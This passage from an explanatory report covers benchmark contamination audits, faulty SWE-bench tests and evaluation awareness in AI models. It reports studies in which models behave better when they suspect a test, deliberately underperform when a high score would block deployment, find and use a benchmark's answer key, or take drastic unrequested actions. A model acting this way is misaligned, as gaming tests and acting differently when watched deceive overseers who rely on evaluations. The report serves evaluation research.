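where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that solves the original and one of the two new versions has *D* = 0.5 on that question. The average over all questions, Δ, is the model's advantage on the public wording.

A positive Δ doesn't prove contamination, because the new versions may be slightly harder. The advantage has two parts:

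$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

Here τ is the part due to exposure, and *b* is the gap that the rewriting would have caused without exposure. To estimate *b*, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions that had never been public. Each has a first version in the benchmark's style and two rewrites. No model can have seen any of them, so exposure cannot explain *b*<sub>C</sub>, the gap between the first versions and the rewrites.

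Rewriting might affect these control questions differently from the benchmark questions. The audit therefore assumes that *b* and *b*<sub>C</sub> differ by at most a stated amount, ρ. If the interval for Δ runs from *L*<sub>Δ</sub> to *U*<sub>Δ</sub> and the interval for the control gap from *L*<sub>C</sub> to *U*<sub>C</sub>, the *sensitivity interval* for τ is

$$\left[L_\Delta - U_C - \rho,\; U_\Delta - L_C + \rho\right]$$

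Suppose the interval for a model's advantage on the public wording runs from 2 to 10 points, the control interval runs from −3 to 5, and ρ is 2. The part of the advantage due to exposure then lies between 2 − 5 − 2 = −5 and 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 points. The model clearly does better on the public wording, but because this range includes zero, we cannot conclude from the audit that exposure is the reason.

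The audit's data cannot confirm the choice of ρ, but readers can at least see the number and dispute it. The choice matters a great deal. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits in which the true mismatch was 5 points. Assuming no mismatch gave intervals that contained the right value only 44.5% of the time. Assuming 2.5 points raised this to 93.1%. Assuming the full 5 points raised it to almost 100%, but the intervals were twice as wide as those that assumed no mismatch.

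The audit covered five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their advantage on the public wording ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points. Opoku and Banahene had decided in advance to claim an effect of exposure only if both the interval for Δ and the sensitivity interval excluded zero, with ρ set at 2 points. None of the ten model-benchmark pairs met this rule.

The rule produces few false positives but misses most real effects. When Opoku and Banahene added a 10-point advantage to simulated audits of the same size, the rule detected it in only 5% of audits for GSM8K and 11% for ARC. Detecting it in 58% of GSM8K audits would take 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions. A small control set can also mislead. On ARC, one model scored 8.8 points worse on the original versions of the 40 control questions than on the rewrites. If Opoku and Banahene had treated that gap as exact, they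 would have reported an exposure effect of 5 to 15 points.

Two other faults distorted the scores far more. The audit's original limit on answer length cut off almost 30% of one model's GSM8K answers, and the scoring program did not recognise the model's usual answer format. After Opoku and Banahene fixed both faults, the model's score on the public questions rose from 71% to 93%. The gap between scores on the original and new versions stayed below 1 point, because the faults had affected both versions about equally.

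### How much a paraphrase comparison misses

Opoku and Banahene also tested how much of a known leak such a comparison would reveal. They trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the original wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions, and repeated the training four times for each model. Training can also change a model's general ability. In one run, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9 points lower on the other 100 questions after training. Opoku and Banahene therefore measured each gain as the change on the leaked questions minus the change on the others.

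| Model | Gain on leaked wording (points) | Gain on unseen paraphrases (points) | Visible difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, the leak raised scores by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases that had not leaked. An audit measures only the 6-point difference, so about 76% of the effect went undetected (95% interval 50% to 113%). A share above 100% means that a model gained more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording, as StableLM did. The paraphrases keep the numbers and the answer, so a model that has learned the problem can solve them too.

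The exact share is uncertain because the models were small, the leak was concentrated, and the gains varied widely. In one run, OLMo lost 34 points on the unleaked questions, so part of its apparent gain came from forgetting less about the leaked ones.

On ARC, comparing scores on the original and reworded questions could miss a leak entirely, because the reworded versions keep the same answer options. Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM on 100 questions, each followed by the text of the correct option. It gained 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 on the reworded questions, so the comparison would have shown no advantage for the leaked wording. When they reworded the options as well, StableLM still gained about 20 points, averaged over four runs.

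In an earlier attempt, the leaked material gave only the letter of the correct option. The scoring method compared the options' texts, not their letters, and the model's score on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. A leak therefore raises a score only if its form matches how the test is scored.

A null result from a paraphrase audit is therefore weak evidence about total contamination. Suppose an audit shows that exposure raises a model's score on the original wording by at most 5 points more than on paraphrases. If the audit can't detect 76% of the effect, the total inflation could be as high as 5 / 0.24 ≈ 21 points. If it can't detect half, the limit is 10 points. If it can't detect any of the effect, which the interval from 50% to 113% allows, the audit sets no limit. The 76% share was measured on four small models, so these figures show only how weak the evidence can be. A developer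 could also train a model on paraphrases and pass the audit.

Remembering an old answer doesn't help a model solve new problems with new answers, like those in GSM1k. But evaluators have to show that the new problems are as difficult as the old ones, and a model that has practised the same pattern may do well on both.

### Does contamination change which model ranks higher?

Many people who consult a benchmark only want to know which model is better. If contamination raises every model's score by the same amount, the order stays the same. Xiao and Cheng tested this using results released with ConStat for 47 public models on GSM8K, ARC and two other benchmarks. They ranked the models by their scores on the original questions and again by their scores on paraphrases. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, where 1 means the same order, and no model moved more than three places.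 Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an advantage on the original questions that held up against both paraphrases and newly written questions.

To check that the method could detect contamination, they also ran it on models from the ConStat study that had been trained on test questions. These models scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. The subtraction was necessary because rewording made the questions in HellaSwag, one of the four benchmarks, so much harder that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

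The planted leaks in CleanScore weaken the main result. If a leak also helps on paraphrases, a contaminated model may keep most of its unfair advantage in both rankings, and the rankings will agree even if both are wrong. The comparison with newly written questions is better evidence, with a correlation of 0.972 overall but only 0.862 on HellaSwag.

This study supports the claim that contamination "inflates scores" less than it supports the claim about rankings, because its method compares models with one another and cannot detect inflation that they all share. Xiao and Cheng rely on earlier research for evidence of shared inflation.

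Angulo and colleagues argue that contamination disrupts the order of models because the inflation depends on a model's scale. Both positions can be right if inflation differed little among these 47 models. They are older open models, and the study provides little evidence about newer ones or about developers who hide contamination on purpose. A single contaminated model can also rank far too high while the rest of the order stays correct. One of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrased questions.

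The result therefore supports using a public benchmark to choose between models whose scores are far apart, unless there is a particular reason to suspect one of them. When scores are close, a few leaked tasks can change the ranking. Anthropic lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so five extra successes due to leaks would move GPT-5.2 from third place to first.

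A stable ranking does not help anyone who needs the score itself. A company that wants to know how many of its jobs a model will complete needs an accurate success rate, and so does a developer that has promised extra safeguards above a certain score. Comparisons with human experts also require accurate scores. Trends over time are doubtful too, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn a benchmark's questions.

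### Why OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026, it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two issues that would distort a score in opposite directions.

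One issue was earlier exposure to the test material, which raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score.

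The other was faulty tests, which mostly lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used another name. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

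METR had found only one wrongly rejected solution on 27 problems from the same benchmark, but OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, where faulty tests should be more common. OpenAI's 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, and amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If those 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

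Exposure especially helps on the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. A model without that exposure could write a good solution and still fail. Removing the faulty tests would help such a model but would not eliminate the exposure.

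OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but it withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken according to an automated review with human checks, and 249 according to a group of engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

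Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault engineers most often chose was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete solutions pass. About another 25% had other faults, mainly overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, so they must have passed at least some of that 25%. They may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered the original code or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

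## What changes when a model can tell that it is being tested?

A model that has never seen a test's questions may still notice that it is being tested, because tests can contain things that are rare in real use. Examples include a request that ends with four labelled options, or evidence of a company's crime left where an AI agent will find it.

People use "evaluation awareness" for three different things:

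- a model's ability to tell tests from real use when someone asks it to
- its recognition of a test when nobody has asked, whether or not it says so
- a change in its behaviour because of that recognition

Only a change in behaviour biases a result. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes the situation for real and in 2% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in half of the test cases and never in real use. The test then measures 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, while the rate in real use is 10%. In general,

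$$\text{bias} = (r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}}) \times (m_1 - m_0)$$

where *r* is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, *m*<sub>1</sub> is its misbehaviour rate when it does and *m*<sub>0</sub> its rate when it doesn't. Here the bias is 0.5 × (2 − 10) = −4 points. It would be zero if suspicion made no difference to behaviour, and also if the model suspected a test equally often in real use. The formula treats suspicion as all or nothing, and assumes that the test and real use are otherwise alike.

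### Telling tests from real use when asked

In 2025, Needham and colleagues were the first to measure this ability systematically. They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The usual score for this task, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

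Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each of 12 models up to five questions about each transcript. They selected the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones.

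Whether a model says a transcript comes from a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never said "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Ratings of how natural a transcript seems also depend on which model wrote it. Every judge found real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 more natural than real sessions with other models, and the identity of the writer explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. A model can therefore seem good or bad at spotting tests because of which models' real conversations the researchers collected.

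Asking a model whether it is being tested may also suggest a possibility it would not otherwise have considered. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't change if the question raises them all equally, but the question may raise some more than others. No one has checked whether models answer honestly, either. With those reservations, Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on how well a model spots tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one without being asked.

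### Recognising a test without being asked

The simplest evidence that a model spontaneously recognizes a test is its own written reasoning. In a March 2026 research post, OpenAI tracked how often the reasoning of its model o3 included a statement that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. During a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, the share of alignment-test samples with such a statement rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that training included no alignment tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

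A model can also recognise a test without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The Anthropic researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

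The team took 50 random points in each of the model's responses, generated a description at each, and had a language model judge whether it referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports test awareness in 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The model never voiced suspicion in the destructive-coding test. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations, and the team used this 4% as a rough noise level. Ten of the 16 tests exceeded 5%, and in seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test.

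These descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the text, and nobody can check them against what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether measured awareness fell when they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests. It fell or stayed level in every test, though several of the differences were within the noise.

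These percentages don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested. A transcript is flagged if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so if each description independently had a 0.6% chance of doing so, 26% of transcripts would be flagged. With 500 descriptions per transcript, 95% would be. The method can also miss recognition, because 50 points are a small sample of a long response. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model itself mentioned being tested. The researchers therefore recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions. The 26% result on SWE-bench Verified is also not evidence that Opus 4.6 wrote different code on the problems it recognised.

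### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Transcripts alone can't show how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. A blatant scenario may both arouse more suspicion and tempt the model more strongly, so transcripts in which the model suspects a test could contain more misbehaviour even if suspicion itself reduced it. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers have to vary it while keeping the scenario the same.

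OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran such an experiment. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how gaps between test and ordinary behaviour weaken safety claims, reports that suppressing the models' reasoning about their situation increased covert behaviour, while introducing reasoning about a test decreased it. This is direct evidence that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. In the same project, the two organisations trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

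Unstated reasoning can affect behaviour too. In a toy task, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt (the developer's background instructions) said that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this might be an alignment test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered one activation so that its description mentioned a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The task concerns grading more than testing, and the researchers call the model's behaviour on this prompt brittle.

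A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model answers a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers, which it can falsify. During o3's training, the model reasoned more and more about who might be checking and what would earn a reward, yet its rate of misbehaviour at the end was close to the rate at the start. A model may also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want, for example by deciding that they will reward it for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

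### Which way the result is biased

A model that recognises a test can react in at least four ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Reaction | Effect on the result | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves better because someone may be watching | Misbehaviour rate too low | Misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress the suspicion |
| Behaves worse because nothing seems real | Misbehaviour rate too high | Misbehaviour falls when the same temptation appears in a more realistic setting |
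| Hides its ability | Capability score too low | The score rises when a high score no longer has a bad consequence |
| Exploits the test | Capability score too high | The score falls when evaluators block access to the answers |

The OpenAI and Apollo experiment supports the first reaction, but the evidence for the second is weaker. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. This is consistent with a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake, but the nudges alone may have caused the sabotage.

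To check whether models hide their abilities, OpenAI used two versions of a question-and-answer test. In the first, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, and in the second, that scoring below it will. Reasoning about the evaluation increased markedly during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to fail. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples from that version, up from 1.7% late in its capability training. This would not show up in a test where the model is never told the consequences of its score.

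Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, noticed that a question was oddly specific, guessed that it came from BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can react differently from one test to another, so a developer can't assume that recognition always shifts results in the same direction. Without evidence about the particular test, recognition is a reason to widen the range of plausible values in both directions.

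### Recognition triggered by the task or by the environment

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to find out what lets a model tell that it is being tested (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, April 2026). The researchers had models act as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another language model played the users and produced the tools' output, and software called Petri ran the exchange.

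A model might recognise such a test from its *environment*, because a simulated user sounds wrong or a tool returns implausible files. Or it might recognise the *task*, because people seldom ask an assistant to make its own successor less inclined to protect itself. To separate the two, the researchers compared three sets of transcripts:

- real coding sessions by the Institute's staff with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant
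- the tasks from those sessions, run again in the simulation
- the sabotage scenarios, run in the simulation

The real sessions and their re-runs have the same tasks, so only the environment can reveal that a re-run is a test. The researchers had copied Claude Code's tools and message format closely. When they showed the three Claude models a real session and a re-run and asked which was the test, most did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. The same models could easily tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions. In those scenarios the task revealed the test, and the models' explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

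Recognition triggered by the environment makes *r*<sub>test</sub> higher than *r*<sub>use</sub>, because real users and real tools don't produce the same clues. If the model changes its behavior in response to the clues, the test result is biased. But if the task itself triggers recognition, such as a request to weaken the model's successor, the model will probably also suspect a test when a real researcher makes the same request. If the hypothetical model at the start of this section suspects a test in half of the cases in both settings, it misbehaves in 6% of cases in both, and the test result is correct.

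That argument only works if the same tasks occur in real use. Companies probably don't yet give models many of these high-stakes jobs, so nobody can measure how suspicious a model would be in a real one. A real project may also contain evidence that a simulation lacks, such as years of consistent records, which could make the model less suspicious.

A test may correctly find that a model behaves well, even if the model does so only because it expects to be monitored. OpenAI points out that such a model may misbehave where it thinks nobody keeps records, for instance with a customer whose data the developer must not store. A test would have to include such cases to detect the misbehaviour.

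Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic judge flagged some transcripts, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures include passing remarks, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and that their scenarios might not have created that confidence.

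### Making the scenarios more realistic

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 survey, lists three remedies: making tests more realistic, reducing the information about tests in the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Only developers can control the training data, but outside evaluators can make their tests more realistic.

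Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how much this helps. In their first method, the model that simulates the environment drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. The researchers then showed the model a finished test transcript next to a real one and recorded how often it judged the test more realistic. If it could not tell the two apart, it would pick the test 50% of the time.

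| Model under test | Original tests | Refined tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The gains are real, but most of the gap remains. The gains may be slightly overstated, because copies of the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the outcome.

The second method runs the model inside the software people actually use it with, such as Claude Code. On coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Combining the two methods gave the best result for every model, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%.

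Stated suspicion fell much further. For Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding scenarios, the judges' awareness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 with the real software alone to 0.01 when the researchers added refinement. The comparisons suggest that the model could usually still spot the test, even though its statements alone would make the problem look almost solved. The model probably recognizes tests more often than it says so unprompted, but less often than it can when asked.

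The newer models also did better than the Institute's results suggested. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the simulation continue from them and compared the results with the originals. Neither method on its own brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. In the Institute's study, the best model's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of about 38%. The two studies used different questions and simulations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but evaluators shouldn't assume that an environment one generation of models mistook for real use will also fool the next.

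Making the scenarios more realistic also changed what the tests measured. The refined scenarios were less blatant and more gradual, and some drifted from their instructions, especially those for GPT-5.5. The judges' ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original misbehaviour had consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when no human was available to consult. The refined scenarios never put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 now went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. The change in misbehaviour between the original and refined tests therefore reflects both less suspicion and different temptations, and an evaluator can't use it to measure either effect alone.

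Making tests more realistic also uses money that could go to other kinds of testing. When the researchers spent a similar sum on longer audits with many attempts, they found more concerning behaviour than they did with refinement, but the transcripts were less realistic. The longer audits are a better use of the money for someone who wants to know whether a behaviour can occur rather than how often it does.

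### Suppressing the recognition

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to remove its suspicion directly. They start with the activations from a prompt that says the model is being tested and subtract the activations from a similar prompt that doesn't. The result is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". Subtracting that direction while the model works should make it less suspicious, and adding it should make it more so.

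Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried both on six tests with Opus 4.6, and measured awareness moved in the expected direction on all six. They also re-examined nine alignment tests from Anthropic's audit of the model. In six of these, the model had shown almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, stronger suppression steadily lowered both stated and unstated awareness. These results concern only awareness, but Li and colleagues cite several studies in which the same kind of intervention also changed how safely a model behaved.

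The main objection to suppression is that it replaces one artificial condition with another, since nobody edits a model's activations in ordinary use. Besides removing the belief that this is a test, the edit may remove some of the model's general caution or its wariness of fraud, because the same direction in the activations could carry these too. If misbehaviour rises after the edit, the model may have been hiding it, or the edit may have damaged the model's judgement.

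Two controls would help tell these apart. Researchers could make a random edit of the same size, which should not have the same effect. They could also apply the suppression to ordinary requests that don't arouse suspicion, where it should change nothing.

A second problem remains even if the edit has no side effects. Suppression sets *r*<sub>test</sub> to zero, which matches real use only if the model never suspects a test there. If a high-stakes task would make the hypothetical model suspicious in half of real cases, its true misbehaviour rate is 6%, but a test that removes all suspicion would measure 10%. Suppression is therefore most useful as a stress test. If a model still behaves well across a range of edit strengths, recognition is less likely to explain its good behaviour. If it starts to misbehave, the original result may depend on recognition, but the new rate is not an estimate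 of the rate in real use.

### Comparing recognition in tests and in real traffic

Evaluators can also measure how often the model suspects a test in each setting, without altering the model. The two misbehaviour rates, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub>, can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so under the formula's assumptions the bias can't be larger than the difference between the two rates of suspicion. If a model suspects a test in 8% of test cases and 3% of comparable real ones, the result is off by at most 5 points, whether suspicion makes the model misbehave more or less.

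The published rates are not yet good enough for this calculation. In samples of real use, OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of its staff's conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT traffic. Those figures come from different models and are far below the 20.6% for o3 in alignment tests, but most real conversations are mundane, so comparing them with sabotage scenarios mixes the effect of the task with that of the environment. A fair comparison needs similar tasks on both sides, as in the UK study's re-runs. Replaying real conversations with a new model comes closer to this, and Ahlqvist and colleagues report that it brings awareness near the level in real traffic.

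The rates must also include cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down. In a record-falsification scenario, the share of o3 samples with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model could have learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing such reasoning down, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. Discarding every transcript that mentions a test would leave in any where the model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

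Even an accurate comparison may not be precise enough. A limit of 5 points is useful for a coding benchmark where models score around 70%, but it does little for a developer who wants to show that a model sabotages its work less than once in a thousand tasks.

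## How is the range in which a test gives reliable readings found?

Laboratories that test medicines have to find this range before they use a method. A method for measuring the active ingredient in a tablet may be accurate near the amount on the label but inaccurate far from it. EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), the European edition of an international standard, therefore requires a *reportable range*, the range of values within which the method is suitably accurate and precise. For a tablet's active ingredient, this is usually 80% to 120% of the amount on the label, or 80 to 120 mg for a 100 mg tablet.

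The laboratory finds the range by measuring samples whose content it already knows. The guideline recommends at least five concentrations to check that the signal rises as it should. For accuracy, it gives the example of three measurements at each of three concentrations. If the instrument later reads 150 mg, the tablet probably contains too much, but nobody has shown that the method is accurate at that level, so the laboratory can't present 150 mg as a validated measurement. At the lower end, a signal about three times the background noise is enough to detect a substance, and one about ten times the noise is enough to measure it. Between these two levels, the laboratory can report that the substance is present but can't reliably say how much there is.

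The guideline allows a laboratory that can't make suitable samples to extrapolate beyond the ones it has, if it justifies doing so. The laboratory must also write down its criteria before the study begins, and repeat some or all of the work if the method changes or moves to another laboratory.

The *range of validity* of an AI test is the set of conditions and values within which its results are accurate enough for a stated purpose. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR has set an upper limit for it and published its statistical model.

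### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures the difficulty of each task in human working time. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert.

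An AI agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating, and also check that the agent had a large enough budget. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of passing a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

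With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is close to METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a 72-minute task, 56% at an 8-hour task and 37% at a 30-hour task. These lengths describe how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent usually works several times faster.

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance of passing each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs of the same tasks would therefore add much less information than new tasks.

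### Why a test loses resolution at its ends

A test that is far too easy or far too hard for two models can't show which is better. Researchers can use METR's model to calculate how much resolution a test loses in such cases.

If an agent's horizon rises slightly, its chance of passing a given task rises in proportion to β*p*(1−*p*). The result of a single attempt also varies by chance, with variance *p*(1−*p*). The information that one attempt gives about the horizon (on a logarithmic scale) is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

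$$I = \frac{[\beta p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

It is greatest when the agent passes half the time.

| Chance of passing | *p*(1−*p*) | Information compared with a 50% task | Tasks needed to match 100 tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 64% | 156 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 19% | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% | 2,525 |

The table applies equally to hard tasks. A task the agent passes 5% of the time is as uninformative as one it passes 95% of the time.

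The total number of tasks therefore says little about a test's precision for a particular model. What matters is how many tasks are near that model's level, and whether they lie on both sides of it. The evaluators have to estimate β from the same data, and the standard error of log *h* is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(\log h) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{W} + \frac{(\bar{x} - \log h)^2}{S}}$$

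*W* is the sum of *p*(1−*p*) over all tasks, x̄ is the average log task length, and *S* is the spread of the log lengths around x̄. Both x̄ and *S* weight each task by *p*(1−*p*). The second term grows as the horizon moves away from the tasks that supply the information, because a small error in the slope then shifts the 50% crossing a long way.

Suppose a test has 180 independent tasks, 30 at each of six lengths: 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes, then about 4 and 17 hours. With β at 0.6 and one attempt per task, the test would give these intervals for models with different true horizons:

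| True horizon | Chance of passing the longest tasks | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16% | 35 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 30% | 2 to 9 hours |
| 17 hours | 50% | 6 to 46 hours |
| 68 hours | 70% | 12 to 375 hours |

Every row uses the same test tasks, but for the last model the 50% crossing lies beyond all the data, so its position depends on the fitted slope. The intervals also assume that success follows the logistic curve. If it doesn't, the reading for the last model could be wrong by more than its interval allows for.

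Other conditions can also limit what a test can measure, such as how reliable a user needs a model to be. In notes published by METR, one of the original paper's authors explains why METR can't report 99% time horizons. Doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% broken or mislabelled. If 2% of tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

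### METR's 16-hour limit

METR's January 2026 version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. According to METR (2026), 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version. METR had actual human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. None takes more than 30 hours.

Adding long tasks made the readings more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate in the first version to 2.3 times in the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

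On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, so any figure above that depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

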